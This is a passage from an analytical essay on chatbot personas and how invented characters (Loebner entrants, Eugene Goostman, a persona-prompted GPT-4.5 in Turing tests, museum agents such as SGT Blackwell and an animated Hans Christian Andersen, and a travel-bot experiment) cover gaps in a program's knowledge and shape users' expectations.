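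According to Whalen, as reported by Hutchens, judges seldom took up topics that the program offered, and they typed things nobody would say to a stranger. They had little patience with "I don't know" and were more comfortable with a non sequitur. They agreed that the cleaner had the best-defined personality of the programs, yet Weintraub's program, which was very good at non sequiturs, won again. These are one losing contestant's impressions, but they give some reason to doubt that a good background makes a character's admissions of ignorance acceptable.

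Hutchens entered the 1996 contest with a program that played a talkative Australian modelled on himself. He wrote it in a month to show how little the contest required. After reading old transcripts, he concluded that word-for-word repetition exposed programs more than anything else, so he gave his program hundreds of templates and made sure it never reused a line. When asked what it does, it replies, "Well, I know what I do, but I refuse to tell you!" He also mentions a contestant whose program typed so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions, which left less time to find the gaps in its knowledge.

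### Suzette, Rosette and Angela

Bruce and Sue Wilcox won the Loebner contest twice and came second once in three years, with a new character each time. *Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) explains how their designs changed. Suzette began as a technician in a colony on Mars, became an art student in Hawaii, and finally turned out to be a clone with implanted memories. These memories were breaking down, which "accounted for her inability to answer everything". The Wilcoxes call the result confusing. Failing memories can excuse as many gaps as whimsy can, but a clone who has them would do little to reassure a judge looking for a machine.

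In 2010, Suzette fooled a judge by reacting as a person might when he kept repeating a question. He had asked how she was going to vote, and she had dodged the question. The program tracked repetition and had a simple model of her mood, so she asked him to stop, became angrier, gave up in despair and then grew bored. The judge concluded that she was human, although she still hadn't told him how she would vote.

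Angela, the third character, is a cat with a 25-page biography. About 18 per cent of her roughly 16,000 rules are what the Wilcoxes call quibbles, loose replies to a kind of question she has no real answer for. For example, she may answer "Does he like fruit?" with "You'd have to ask him that." She usually then moves on to her next prepared remark, so she keeps the initiative. One version skipped the quibble when a tester made a statement instead of asking a question. Testers disliked this because they wanted some sign that she had heard them.

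When a chatbot asks people a question, they ask it the same question back, a problem that DOCTOR mostly avoided by being a therapist. The Wilcoxes therefore made sure that Angela could answer whatever she asked, and they tested her on 585 such questions. They attribute her advantage over Suzette mainly to prepared responses to what users say back to her, including more than 1,500 replies to "why". In the same position, Suzette and Rosette could mostly only stall. These are the designers' own judgements, not measurements, but the designers had every incentive to find a good excuse for not answering, and they still put their effort into answers.

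The Wilcoxes add that a chatbot would need very little knowledge if the illusion held, but that it can't hold because ordinary chat covers too many subjects. They observe that commercial service bots do better because nobody expects a bank's chatbot to keep up a general conversation. A library that gave its chatbot a human persona, such as Marjorie from the front desk, would lose some of that advantage.

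### Eugene Goostman's three excuses

Eugene Goostman is a chatbot that poses as a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa with a guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko created it in 2001, and Demchenko, who is from Odesa himself, wrote the boy's story at the start. Veselov told The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014) that they wanted someone who felt real and "couldn't just create a Professor Dumbledore". *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (Owano, 2012) quotes him explaining the choice of age: thirteen is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". In MPR News' *Human or machine?*, he said that the boy can claim to know anything, but at his age it is reasonable that he doesn't know everything.

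Eugene's age excuses his ignorance of facts, but not the program's failure to interpret a sentence, which is where Whalen's cleaner failed. His nationality excuses that, since a boy writing in his second language may well misread a question or answer it in odd grammar. Sandberg (2014), in *Eugene the Turing test-beating teenbot reveals more about humans than computers*, identifies a third excuse. Eugene couldn't solve a simple logic problem that a real thirteen-year-old probably could, but a teenager might also refuse to try. No earlier contest character had a separate, ordinary reason for each of these failures.

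In June 2012, Eugene won a contest at Bletchley Park with 30 judges, 25 hidden people and five programs, fooling the judges 29 per cent of the time. Two years later, the University of Reading ran another contest, in which each judge held five-minute chats with a person and a machine at the same time. Thirty judges had 300 conversations, and 10 judges took Eugene for a boy. Kevin Warwick of the university declared that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time.

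A score of 10 out of 30 is weak evidence of a milestone. If two of those ten judges had decided otherwise, Eugene would have scored 27 per cent. With so few verdicts, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 51 per cent, so the rise from 2012 may be due to chance. A third is also not very high. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a two-party test in which judges accepted real people as human 67 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent. The judges and rules were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that Eugene was closer to ELIZA than to a person.

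His replies give the same impression. The Calvert Journal asked him 23 personal questions, including ones about his greatest regret and his favourite names. He turned at least five of them back on the questioner ("No, tell me about yours first") and dodged most of the others. His age doesn't explain these evasions, since a thirteen-year-old may know little history but still knows when he was happiest. When Owano asked what Odesa is like in July, he mentioned the many nationalities who live there, which fits a boy from Odesa but doesn't answer her question.

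Critics said the character had gamed the test by lowering judges' expectations. Sandberg thought Eugene would have had a harder time as a fifty-year-old professor, though he credited the programmers with real skill in managing a conversation. Veselov replied that adults don't know everything either, that many people, himself included, make mistakes in English, and that such a chatbot is harder to build than it looks. He answered the complaint that five minutes was too short by saying that Turing had specified that length. He also said that the test is about imitating humans, not artificial intelligence, and that he was unsure whether Eugene was an achievement in computer science.

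In the last reply, he concedes most of what the critics wanted. If the test measures imitation, then choosing someone easy to imitate is legitimate, and winning is little evidence of intelligence. His point that adults also have knowledge gaps is weaker, because judges expect far fewer gaps in adults, which was his own stated reason for making the boy thirteen. Both sides also assumed that the boy's age had helped the program pass as human. Nobody tested this by entering the same program with a professor as its persona, and Veselov himself credited an improved "dialog controller" with making the 2014 conversations more human.

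### A nineteen-year-old who knows less than the model

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested the same language model with and without a character, a comparison the contests had lacked. In their three-party test, a judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then decided which one was human. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, as judge or as hidden human.

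One prompt said only that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. The other described a character. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints part of it: a 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games, is a bit nerdy and introverted, and doesn't try very hard to seem human. Jones and Bergen's prompt also said that the character lacked "expansive world knowledge". The reprint gives the number of games that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won.

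| GPT-4.5's wins | With the character | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) |
| Students | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 18 of 65 (27.7%) |
| Together | 185 of 254 (72.8%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |

The character raised the win rate by 37 percentage points, a difference too large for chance to explain. The margin of error is about 10 points either way if every game is treated as independent, and somewhat wider in practice because the same judges played several games. With the character, judges chose the model over the real person nearly three times in four. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 per cent of its games with the character and 38 per cent without, while ELIZA won 23 per cent and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won 21 per cent.

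Eugene's age hid his program's shortcomings, whereas the 19-year-old persona hides how much GPT-4.5 knows, since the model could answer many questions that would stump a gamer of that age. Dolan reports that judges tended to guess "human" when a partner made small typing errors, answered directly without sounding formal, or seemed not to know about some topic. Cynthia Clay had faced the same expectation of gaps in a person's knowledge when she discussed Shakespeare in 1991.

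It is unclear how much of the 37 points came from the character's ignorance, because the prompt changed its age, interests, attitude and knowledge all at once. Another study suggests that much of the difference came from the character's manner. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) had 50 students read transcripts in which GPT-4o followed different prompts. The students judged it human 84 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for informal language and spelling mistakes, 64 per cent when it asked for sarcasm and moodiness, and 30 per cent when it only asked the model to seem human. They judged real people human 73 per cent of the time. Every prompt also included a name, a location and some recent news, so those details alone were not enough to make the model convincing. Judges who thought a partner was human cited informal tone and general plausibility, but also a compelling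 backstory.

In an earlier public test by the same researchers, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdict (35 per cent), followed by social and emotional traits (27 per cent). *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cautions that such explanations only suggest what influenced the judges. A more direct check would be to remove the sentence about limited knowledge from the 19-year-old's prompt while keeping the slang and the shyness.

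In 2026 Jones and Bergen published a fuller version of their study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with a new experiment in which 205 people had fifteen minutes instead of five. When given a character to play, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa again won 56 per cent, so the extra time did not help people to detect LLaMa. GPT-5's score can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 73 per cent because GPT-5 was not in the first experiment.

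Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), provides evidence against this. The researchers gave a language model the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own role. With that role, the model passed the test across 36 games. The researchers also added one instruction, which kept each reply to about the length of the human's. This may have mattered a good deal, because in a group-chat version of the test, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), models with tailored personalities still wrote messages more than three times as long as people's.

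### What judges want and what users want

Contest judges deliberately look for gaps in a chatbot's knowledge. Veselov told The Calvert Journal that most people who talk to Eugene just want to prove that he isn't human, and Whalen's judges wanted the same. Visitors to a botanical garden's website mostly want to know when it closes, so a far smaller share of their messages will ask something the chatbot can't answer. In this respect a contest is a harder test than ordinary use, and a character that passes one has shown that its excuses work even on suspicious people.

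On the other hand, a judge doesn't need the answer. When Eugene declines to name his greatest regret and asks about the judge's own, the judge loses only a few seconds. A parent who asks whether a pram will fit through the door of the second glasshouse, and is asked where she comes from instead, still doesn't know. Whalen found that judges preferred a non sequitur to "I don't know". A garden that followed that preference would give visitors the less helpful reply, because after "I don't know" they would at least know to ask someone else.

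Contest judges are also strangers who meet the character only once. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the students detected GPT-4.5 more often than the Prolific participants did, whether or not it played the character. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students could ask each other about campus life. A chatbot playing a museum apprentice or a night watchman claims to work in a real place, and some of the people who write to it will know that place well. A regular visitor could similarly ask the watchman about the gate that always sticks.

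The biggest difference is that a contest entrant succeeds only by convincing the judge that it is a person, which a working assistant doesn't need to do. SGT Blackwell could refer a question about his weight to a real human because everyone could see that he wasn't one, but that reply would have ended his chances of passing a Turing test.

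## Characters on public display and what visitors ask them

The Cooper-Hewitt National Design Museum in New York exhibited SGT Blackwell from December 2006 to July 2007. Unlike contest judges, the museum's visitors were not trying to expose him as a machine. According to a sign, the University of Southern California had created him and he could take one question at a time, which visitors asked by pressing a button and speaking.

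In *What would you ask a Conversational Agent?*, Robinson, Traum and colleagues studied the recordings. The software logged about 150,000 utterances in the first three months. The researchers transcribed 12,000 to see what sorts of things people said, then classified 1,000 of them, from 251 speakers, by what the speaker wanted and what the sergeant had just said. Speakers took four turns on average, and the longest conversation had eighteen.

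### What people asked the sergeant

In 789 of the 1,000 utterances, the speaker raised a subject of their own choosing, and 634 of those were requests for information.

| Subject | Requests | Share | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| His life | 293 | 46% | Whether he was married |
| His likes and opinions | 136 | 21% | His favourite food |
| Soldiering and war | 114 | 18% | How hot it is in Baghdad |
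| His purpose and abilities | 53 | 8% | "how many questions can you answer?" |
| His feelings and surroundings | 38 | 6% | "are you having a good day?" |

Only 21 of the 634 asked about his technology or used words that suit a machine, such as "when were you created" instead of "when were you born". The other 96.7 per cent treated him as a man with a past, opinions and experiences.

Visitors who asked the sergeant where he was born were playing along, and need not have believed he was born anywhere, since the sign said who had made him. The sign also suggested five questions, four of them personal (his name, his birthplace, when he joined the army and his favourite music). Robinson and colleagues think this list explains why so many people asked about music, and it may have influenced the other questions too. The sergeant also had no job at the museum, so visitors had little else to ask him,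 though one asked, "listen soldier where is the toilet?"

Very few people tested his general knowledge. The researchers counted 40 utterances in a category that combined questions such as "what is the theory of relativity?" with requests to turn round and offers of a Big Mac. This offers some reassurance to a designer who worries that visitors will quiz a museum soldier on physics.

### The questions a character brings with it

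Fictional characters can deflect questions about physics more easily than personal questions. Robinson and colleagues point out that an ordinary question-answering system can reply "I don't know" to anything outside its files and still make sense. In their words, it has "failed a knowledge test, but passed the conversational one". A character who is a sergeant fails both tests if he doesn't know whether he has children.

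Questions about the sergeant's life and tastes made up 429 of the 1,000 utterances. A nameless search screen there would have attracted hardly any of them. The invented railway museum example assumed that the apprentice would get ten personal questions per hundred messages, compared with about 43 for the sergeant. Her share would probably be lower than his because he was an exhibit and she was meant to be useful, but ten now looks too low.

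The sergeant had clips about his biography, so not every extra question is a coverage gap. The log shows that a character can prompt a great many extra questions, but the researchers did not report how many of the 429 those clips covered, so we don't know how many he couldn't answer.

Much of this extra ground is easy to cover. Six subjects accounted for 96 per cent of the questions about his preferences: music, food, colour, films and television, whether he enjoyed the army, and his sexual preference. A writer could prepare answers to those in an afternoon, and nobody could prove them wrong because the character is invented. An excuse is useful for the remaining questions, such as "Do you like vegetarians?"

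Answers lead to further questions. When the sergeant said that he liked red, white and blue, the visitor asked why he liked red. Follow-ups of this kind made up 50 of the 1,000 utterances, and Robinson and colleagues expect more of them as characters get better at answering. Whoever gives a character a favourite colour then has to prepare a reason for it too.

### How much of the failure was the microphone's

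The researchers rated the sergeant's replies in a sample of 150 exchanges on a scale of 1 to 6. The median was 2, and 41 replies (27.3 per cent) scored a 5 or 6, which the researchers counted as good. Another 79 replies (52.7 per cent) were off-topic lines such as "That's classified". At least 30 replies were neither good nor an excuse, because the sergeant played a clip meant for a different question. A cover story can't explain these replies, since he isn't claiming ignorance when he confidently describes his technology to someone who asked about his family.

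The sound quality was poor because the microphone sat on a console in a noisy gallery. The speech recogniser was also trained on recordings of American men, who made up only 71 of the 251 speakers. It made about 70 errors per hundred words, and in Leuski and Traum's tests marks began to fall at about 60. The low marks at the museum are therefore weak evidence about the sergeant's knowledge, and even weaker evidence about his excuses.

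Separating the two causes would require giving the program human transcripts of the same questions and counting how many replies improved. EDGAR's makers ran this test on their virtual butler at a similar error rate, and the transcripts removed about two fifths of his misses. The rest would have happened even with perfect speech recognition. The sergeant's proportions may well have been different, but it would be surprising if speech recognition errors caused all of his misses.

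Some visitors explained the sergeant's failures in human terms. They made 43 comments on his replies, including "Oh I see you have an attitude" and "Private you're not listening…", and Robinson and colleagues noticed that people often used such terms even when the reply had been plainly mechanical. The character did change how visitors described the failure, but Weizenbaum's patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose, whereas these visitors decided that the soldier was rude or inattentive.

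### Why visitors turned down his suggestions

Raters gave high marks to SGT Star's suggested questions. The museum log shows whether people follow such suggestions, which ratings can't. After several off-topic replies, SGT Blackwell used one of five prompts to steer the visitor toward a topic the character could discuss.

One prompt was general: "Why don't you ask me something I know about?" Visitors accepted it 67.4 per cent of the time (31 of 46), and five more asked what he did know about. The other four prompts named a subject, as in "Wouldn't you like to know something about ICT?" (the institute that built him). Visitors accepted only 35 per cent of those, ignored 55 per cent and asked a question of their own, and said no to the remaining 10 per cent.

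Robinson and colleagues suspect that the problem was the prompts' subjects. They say all four specific prompts invited people to talk to the sergeant about himself as a machine, although nearly everyone had chosen to talk to him as a man. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a character should propose subjects from its own life. The botanical garden's night watchman, for example, shouldn't offer to explain his software.

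But the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The researchers counted a prompt as accepted if the visitor then asked something the character could reasonably be expected to know, even if he had no answer. After the general prompt, a visitor who had already planned to ask whether he was married could ask that and be counted as accepting. The specific prompts were a harder test. One of them, "Want to hear something about my training?", doesn't sound like something a machine would say when it comes from a soldier. A cleaner comparison would have used four specific prompts about army life, such as SGT Star's offer to explain his badges.

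Another drawback of the general prompt for the designer is that its success rate includes visitors who agreed to ask about something the sergeant knew but, through no fault of their own, picked a topic he didn't know.

### August, Max and what a log leaves out

Robinson and colleagues compare SGT Blackwell with two earlier museum characters. August, an animated figure in Sweden, could talk about Stockholm, speech technology and the institute that made him. Max was a guide in a German museum, and visitors typed to him. Greetings and personal remarks made up 33 per cent of what people said to August and 13 per cent of what they typed to Max. For SGT Blackwell, greetings, polite phrases and questions that treated him as human came to 70 per cent.

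Max's figure is low because he took the initiative more than the sergeant did, so most of what visitors typed was an answer to him. When the researchers looked only at the questions people asked Max, the social share rose to 38 per cent. His visitors were still curious about him but had fewer chances to ask. This fits the idea that a chatbot which asks questions keeps people away from the gaps in its knowledge, although Max also differed from the others in language, setting, purpose and keyboard.

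August's makers found that 63 per cent of the people who got a suggestion followed it at once, close to the sergeant's rate for his general prompt. But the sergeant's rate for specific subjects was 35 per cent, so it would be unsafe to assume that about two thirds of visitors will follow any character's suggestions.

None of the three museums ran the same installation without the character. Their logs record what people asked, how often the program had a suitable reply, and whether a suggestion changed the subject, but they can't show what the same people would have asked a talking information point with no name or uniform. The Cooper-Hewitt could have fairly measured what the character added by showing the sergeant on some days and a plain screen on others, with the same microphone and sample questions, and comparing the personal questions visitors asked.

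The logs also don't record why a conversation stopped. An average of four turns could mean that visitors got bored or that there was a queue. In a few recordings, the sergeant is still talking when the next person begins, so the previous visitor evidently walked off during one of his long answers.

Robinson and colleagues argue that the more a character pushes its own subjects, the less its makers learn from its logs about what users want to discuss. A designer who writes new material from those logs will add more of what the character already talks about. The sergeant rarely took the initiative, which made him a poor conversationalist but made his logs useful for finding out what people ask.

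### Hans Christian Andersen, who had forgotten most of his tales

The animated Hans Christian Andersen knew only three of his fairy tales in any detail, although people would expect him, like the botanical garden's head gardener, to know his own subject. He was one of the characters built for children to talk to in NICE, a European research project that ran from 2002 to 2005. The aim was to "faithfully represent a familiar historical individual" who talks as he would if he were alive today (Bernsen and Dybkjaer, 2005, *User evaluation of conversational agent h. c. Andersen*).

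*Meet Hans Christian Andersen* (Bernsen and Dybkjær) describes a character who plays Andersen at 55, in his Copenhagen study. Children aged 10 to 18 were to meet him in museums, speak to him in English and point at things on a touch screen. He could discuss *The Little Mermaid*, *The Ugly Duckling* and *The Princess and the Pea*, his life (mostly his childhood), his appearance and children's games. He also had stories about his pen, his travel bag and the 16 pictures on his walls.

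Andersen excuses the gaps in his knowledge by saying he has only recently come back to life. Early in the conversation he warns the child that "there is still much I have to remember or learn again". When a child asks what he uses to write his tales, he says that for the moment he remembers the details of only three, and names them. The Wilcoxes' clone, Suzette, also blamed her memory, but Andersen's excuse is more useful because it explains why an author would forget his own tales and lets him direct the child to the ones he remembers. It is also close to the truth, because he was a prototype and his makers could still give him more material.

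The program recognised the titles of many tales but had no other information about them. *Evaluation of the Second NICE Prototype* (Bernsen, Buisine and colleagues, 2005) explains that the character could therefore show he had understood the question before admitting that he had no more to say. A child who hears this knows that repeating the title more slowly won't help.

He also has an excuse for not knowing about anything after 1875, the year he died. When a child asks whether he likes football, he says he knows about feet, because he has two large ones, and about balls, because he wrote a tale about one. He guesses that people kick the ball around and asks to hear more. This reply uses the character better than any other in the published conversation. But when the child had asked just before whether he liked soccer, he only apologised and suggested they talk about something he knew. The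 joke about feet would have suited either word. A program has to recognise what a question is about to make an excuse that fits it.

#### How he questioned the children

Andersen opened by interviewing the child about their name, age, sex and country, explaining that he was curious about his visitors. Between questions he told stories about himself at the same age. The program made little use of the answers, though the interview looked like an attempt to get to know the child. According to Bernsen, Buisine and colleagues, the child's age determined whether he next asked "boy or girl" or "man or woman", and not much else. No recogniser could hold every first name, so they designed him to cope with names and countries he didn't recognise, using replies such as "Okay", which works after any name.

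He couldn't recognize someone he had already met. If a child said goodbye, stayed silent too long or insulted him until he ended the conversation, he began again by asking the child's name. Still, when the researchers asked the children what needed improving, one suggestion was that he ask more questions.

He asks his best question later in the conversation. After describing how he played theatre as a boy, he wonders whether children today play games that did not exist in his time. A man from the nineteenth century would want to know that, and the child knows more about it than he does, so the question has a clear purpose, unlike DOCTOR's questions.

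#### What he did when he was lost

Andersen's designers explain, in a passage that Robinson and colleagues quote, that when he repeatedly fails to understand, he changes the subject "in order to recover conversational control". In the second version of the program, he could ask the child to repeat the remark, then ask for different wording, then change the subject, and finally end the conversation. In one published exchange, a child asks "can you dance" and Andersen answers "Sorry". The child then asks about the moonwalk, and Andersen says that he still doesn't understand and that it may be one of the many things he doesn't know about yet. The program can't distinguish between mishearing the child and having no information about the moonwalk, and this reply fits either case.

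At other times the Andersen character let the child lead. In the summer of 2003 the team had run a two-week Wizard-of-Oz study at the Andersen museum in Odense, which produced about 500 transcribed conversations. A later summary by the NICE project reports that the people playing Andersen almost always followed when a child changed the subject. The designers copied this in the program. Following the child is more natural than steering the conversation, but it loses the protection that DOCTOR got from asking the questions.

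#### What the children made of him

Thirteen Danish schoolchildren aged 11 to 16 tested him in February 2005. Each talked freely for 15 minutes, then for another 20 with a list of suggestions that included being rude to him to see what happened. The researchers analysed the speech of four of these children in detail and compared it with that of four children whose first language was English.

| What happened to each hundred remarks | Danish children | English-speaking children |
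|---|---|---|
| He understood | 49 | 60 |
| He didn't understand, and asked again, changed the subject or otherwise dealt with it | 36 | 27 |
| He misunderstood | 15 | 13 |

Bernsen and colleagues add the first two rows together and report that he handled 85 and 87 per cent of what the children said. Those figures are generous, because the second row includes replies like "Sorry". Many of those replies followed questions outside his domain, so the researchers expected him to need fewer of them once he knew more. *Chatting freely with animated historical characters*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, quotes a games developer on the project who praised the system because players could ask about things the character didn't know. The replies to such questions ranged from the joke about feet to an apology.

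All the children said that talking to the character was fun, and their answers scored 1.5 overall on a scale from 1 (great) to 3. They were much less happy with how he handled errors and misunderstandings. That was when he made excuses or changed the subject, so the good overall score doesn't show that the cover story worked. The researchers suspected that the children had failed to shorten or rephrase their remarks when he asked them to.

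In an earlier test, in January 2004, hidden people typed in what the children said, so the program received almost perfect text. Children scored that version 1.8 and the later one 1.6 on the same basis, although the later version's speech recogniser got most words wrong. The later version also had fewer graphics faults, more flexible conversation management and a man's voice instead of a woman's. This suggests that the recognition errors didn't outweigh those improvements.

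Many children also asked Andersen about his appearance and character, and he had too few answers, the same kind of gap that SGT Blackwell's visitors would have found. But only about 29 per cent of the remarks that belonged to a particular subject were about his life and person. His study, which had pictures to point at, was a more popular subject than either his life or his person. Giving visitors something else to ask about may be a good way to keep them from asking the character about himself.

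### Cloddy Hans and the uses of slow wits

The NICE project also built a Swedish game in which children talk to characters from Andersen's tales, with Cloddy Hans as their companion. *The NICE Fairy-tale Game System* (Gustafson, Bell and colleagues, 2004) describes him as a bit slow to understand, sometimes apparently hard of hearing, honest and anxious to help. He seems designed to excuse a bad speech recogniser.

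Cloddy Hans's designers gave a different reason. They wanted players to get through the game by talking, so they gave each partner an ability the other lacked. The child can think but can't touch anything, and Cloddy Hans can pick things up but needs instructions. In the first scene, he has to put objects such as a diamond and a magic wand into the right slots of a machine that makes fairy tales. He can't work out the symbols on the slots, so he has to ask the child.

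The companion needs instructions that a cleverer one would not, and this helps the program because it can predict most of what a child will say, such as "go to the shelf", "take the diamond" and "put it there". The designers used the scene to teach children how to speak to the game. The children needed an average of 20.6 utterances to deal with the first object but only 10.5 for the third.

The documents come closest to describing an excuse when they discuss his hesitations. Boye, Gustafson and Wirén (2004), in *Evaluation of the first NICE fairy-tale game prototype*, write that his "ums" give the program time to prepare the next line, but that their more important purpose is to convey his uncertain personality. Boye and Gustafson, in *How to do dialogue in a fairy-tale world*, explain that when the recogniser detected speech but no words, it sent a message that triggered the reaction the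 writers had scripted for that character in that scene. So the designers made his failures suit him, even if that wasn't their stated reason for making him slow.

Fifty-seven children aged 8 to 15 played the second version between November 2004 and March 2005. A hidden operator could correct the program, so it made fewer mistakes than it would have on its own. Afterwards the children rated Cloddy Hans on a list of traits, and the researchers checked whether the ratings depended on how the conversation had gone.

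Bernsen and colleagues were surprised that children's ratings of how stupid the character was didn't measurably change with how often he said he hadn't understood or checked what they meant. When he kept checking, though, children rated him lower for understanding what they said. Bernsen and colleagues suggest that his slow speech and hesitant manner had already shaped how intelligent the children thought he was. If so, the persona kept his failures from making him seem more stupid, but children who liked him and expected little of him could still notice that he kept getting things wrong. The study could also have missed a modest effect on the "stupid" ratings, because it examined dozens of correlations among only 57 children.

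Some of the children took the program's limitations for part of the game. They thought the designers had made Cloddy Hans sluggish to make the game harder, or they treated finding the right words as one of the puzzles. This unusually kind interpretation of a speech recogniser's failures probably depends on having a puzzle to solve, and someone who wants to know when a library closes would be less forgiving.

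His slowness also changed how the children talked. In an earlier experiment, the same team gave some people a fast-talking Cloddy Hans and others a slow one, and people sped up or slowed down to match him. A persona can therefore affect the speech a recogniser receives as well as what people think of the result.

#### The girl at the drawbridge

In the second scene the child meets Karin, who controls a drawbridge and won't lower it until the child gives her something in return. She turns down the first two offers, whatever they are. Twenty-four children met both characters and judged Karin smarter, more like a real person and better at understanding what they said.

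Cloddy Hans and Karin ran on the same kind of software, and they are the closest the project came to a comparison of two personas. The comparison isn't controlled, because the characters had different jobs. Cloddy Hans had to act on each instruction, so when he misheard one, the child saw him walk to the wrong place. Karin gave no sign of whether she had understood. She only had to say what she wanted and find fault with what she got, which takes much less understanding than following an instruction to fetch a diamond.

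In *Providing Computer Game Characters with Conversational Abilities*, Gustafson, Boye and colleagues describe how much each kind of character needs to know. A helper like Cloddy Hans has to know every plot and task in the game. A character with its own aims, like Karin, needs to know only the scenes it appears in, and a minor character can manage with a few facts and the reply "I don't want to chat with you". Unhelpful characters take less work to build and, judging by Karin, may even seem more intelligent. A museum or library can't make much use of this, because the people who write to it want a helper, the kind of character that needs to know the most.

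## Experiments on personas that promise little competence

Cloddy Hans's makers never tried a cleverer character in his role, so it is hard to say how much his reputation for slowness protected him when he failed. Other researchers have isolated this effect by keeping a chatbot's behaviour the same and changing only what people hear about it beforehand. In the formula for visible failures, this changes *e*, the chance that the user expects the chatbot to know the answer.

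Two theories from 1950s research on judgement make opposite predictions about the effect of expectations. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive toward what they expected, so a chatbot seems cleverer to people who were told it was clever. According to contrast theory, people notice the difference between what they expected and what they got, so the same chatbot seems better to people who were told it was dim.

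A simple formula covers both. Let *X* be the rating a person expects to give a chatbot, *P* the rating it would get from someone with no expectations, and *R* the rating the person gives after using it:

$$R = P + k(X - P)$$

Ratings shift toward expectations if *k* is positive (assimilation) and away from them if *k* is negative (contrast). If a chatbot deserves a 3, two users who expect a 2 and a 4 will rate it 2.5 and 3.5 respectively when *k* is 0.5, and 3.5 and 2.5 when *k* is −0.5. A persona that lowers expectations therefore improves ratings only if *k* is negative. When two groups use equally good chatbots, *k* is the difference between their final ratings divided by the difference between their expectations.

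### A toddler who books flights

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compared four descriptions of a travel-planning bot. To choose them, the researchers had a separate group of people rate a longer list for competence and warmth, which psychologists regard as the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. The raters judged a toddler to be warm but not competent, an inexperienced teenager to be neither, a shrewd travel executive to be competent but cold, and a trained professional travel assistant to be both competent and warm. A fifth group of participants got no description.

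Each participant read a one-sentence description of the bot as "modeled after" one of these characters, and rated how usable and warm they expected it to be. They then asked the bot about trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris until they had settled on a hotel and two flights. The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, who did not know which description the participant had read. The workers answered in a neutral tone from a database of hotels and flights. When asked about something that wasn't in the database, the workers said they didn't have that information. Khadpe and colleagues dropped 13 participants who suspected a person was typing, which left 140.

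| Average (1 to 5) | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 |

After use, people rated the chatbot higher on every measure when its description had promised less. For usability, expectations were 0.69 higher with the descriptions that promised more, but final ratings were 0.44 lower, so *k* is about −0.64, a strong contrast effect.

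People who had read a warm description of the bot expected more warmth than the others did (3.53 against 2.71), but afterwards rated it about as warm (3.64 against 3.50). They were also more willing to cooperate with it and wrote more in their conversations, an average of 101 words against 82. These results give designers no reason to make a character cold when they want it to seem less knowledgeable.

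Khadpe and colleagues conclude that users are more tolerant of gaps in a bot's knowledge when they expect little of it, but their figures don't quite show this. On average, neither group was disappointed. People who expected little found the bot more usable than expected by 1.61 points, and those who had read about an executive or a professional did so by 0.48. The researchers did not vary how often the bot lacked an answer. They recommend that future studies look at conversations in which the bot fails at the task, which may happen every day with a limited-domain assistant that has many coverage gaps.

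The persona also consisted of a single sentence. The worker behind "the toddler" wrote like a polite adult, and in every group, participants who asked for missing information got a plain refusal with an apology. The experiment therefore tested a modest introduction followed by plain refusals, with no in-character replies. A bot that talked like a toddler would have made the trip much harder to plan. The bot got its higher ratings without making excuses, so designers may not need to write any.

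It is less clear whether a modest character is better than no character. People who got no description expected a usability of 2.99, almost as high as what the high-competence group expected after reading about an executive or a professional. Khadpe and colleagues report that the low-competence group gave the highest ratings after use, but their published tests of those ratings compare it only with the high-competence group.

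Participants may also have judged the bot by a different standard. Someone who has just read about a toddler may give full marks to a performance they would rate a 3 from a travel professional, without being any keener to use the bot again. Records of who used it again the next week would help to settle this, but participants only said, after a single conversation, what they thought they would do.

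#### Checking the statistics

Some of the published statistics are inconsistent. For expected usability, the paper reports an *F* of 8.71 on 1 and 108 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.001, but that *F* with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.004. The degrees of freedom are more likely to be the misprint, because the printed averages and standard deviations give an *F* of about 8.8 if the group without a description is included, and that test has 2 and 137 degrees of freedom and a p-value well below 0.001. The finding holds either way, since a direct comparison of the low and high groups gives an *F* of about 17.

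The results after use are more convincing. The *F* of 6.49 for usability corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, and the *F* of 13.31 for intention to adopt corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0004, both in line with what the paper reports. Each side of the comparison had only 56 people, so the effects could still be much larger or smaller than the averages suggest. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 0.1 to 0.8 for usability and about 0.4 to 1.3 for intention to adopt.

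Khadpe and colleagues calculated that 125 participants would be enough to detect a small effect, which they put at *f* = 0.05. Detecting an effect that small would take thousands of participants. The study was big enough to detect the large differences it found, but it may have missed modest effects where it reported none, as for warmth on intention to adopt.

### The same description puts people off

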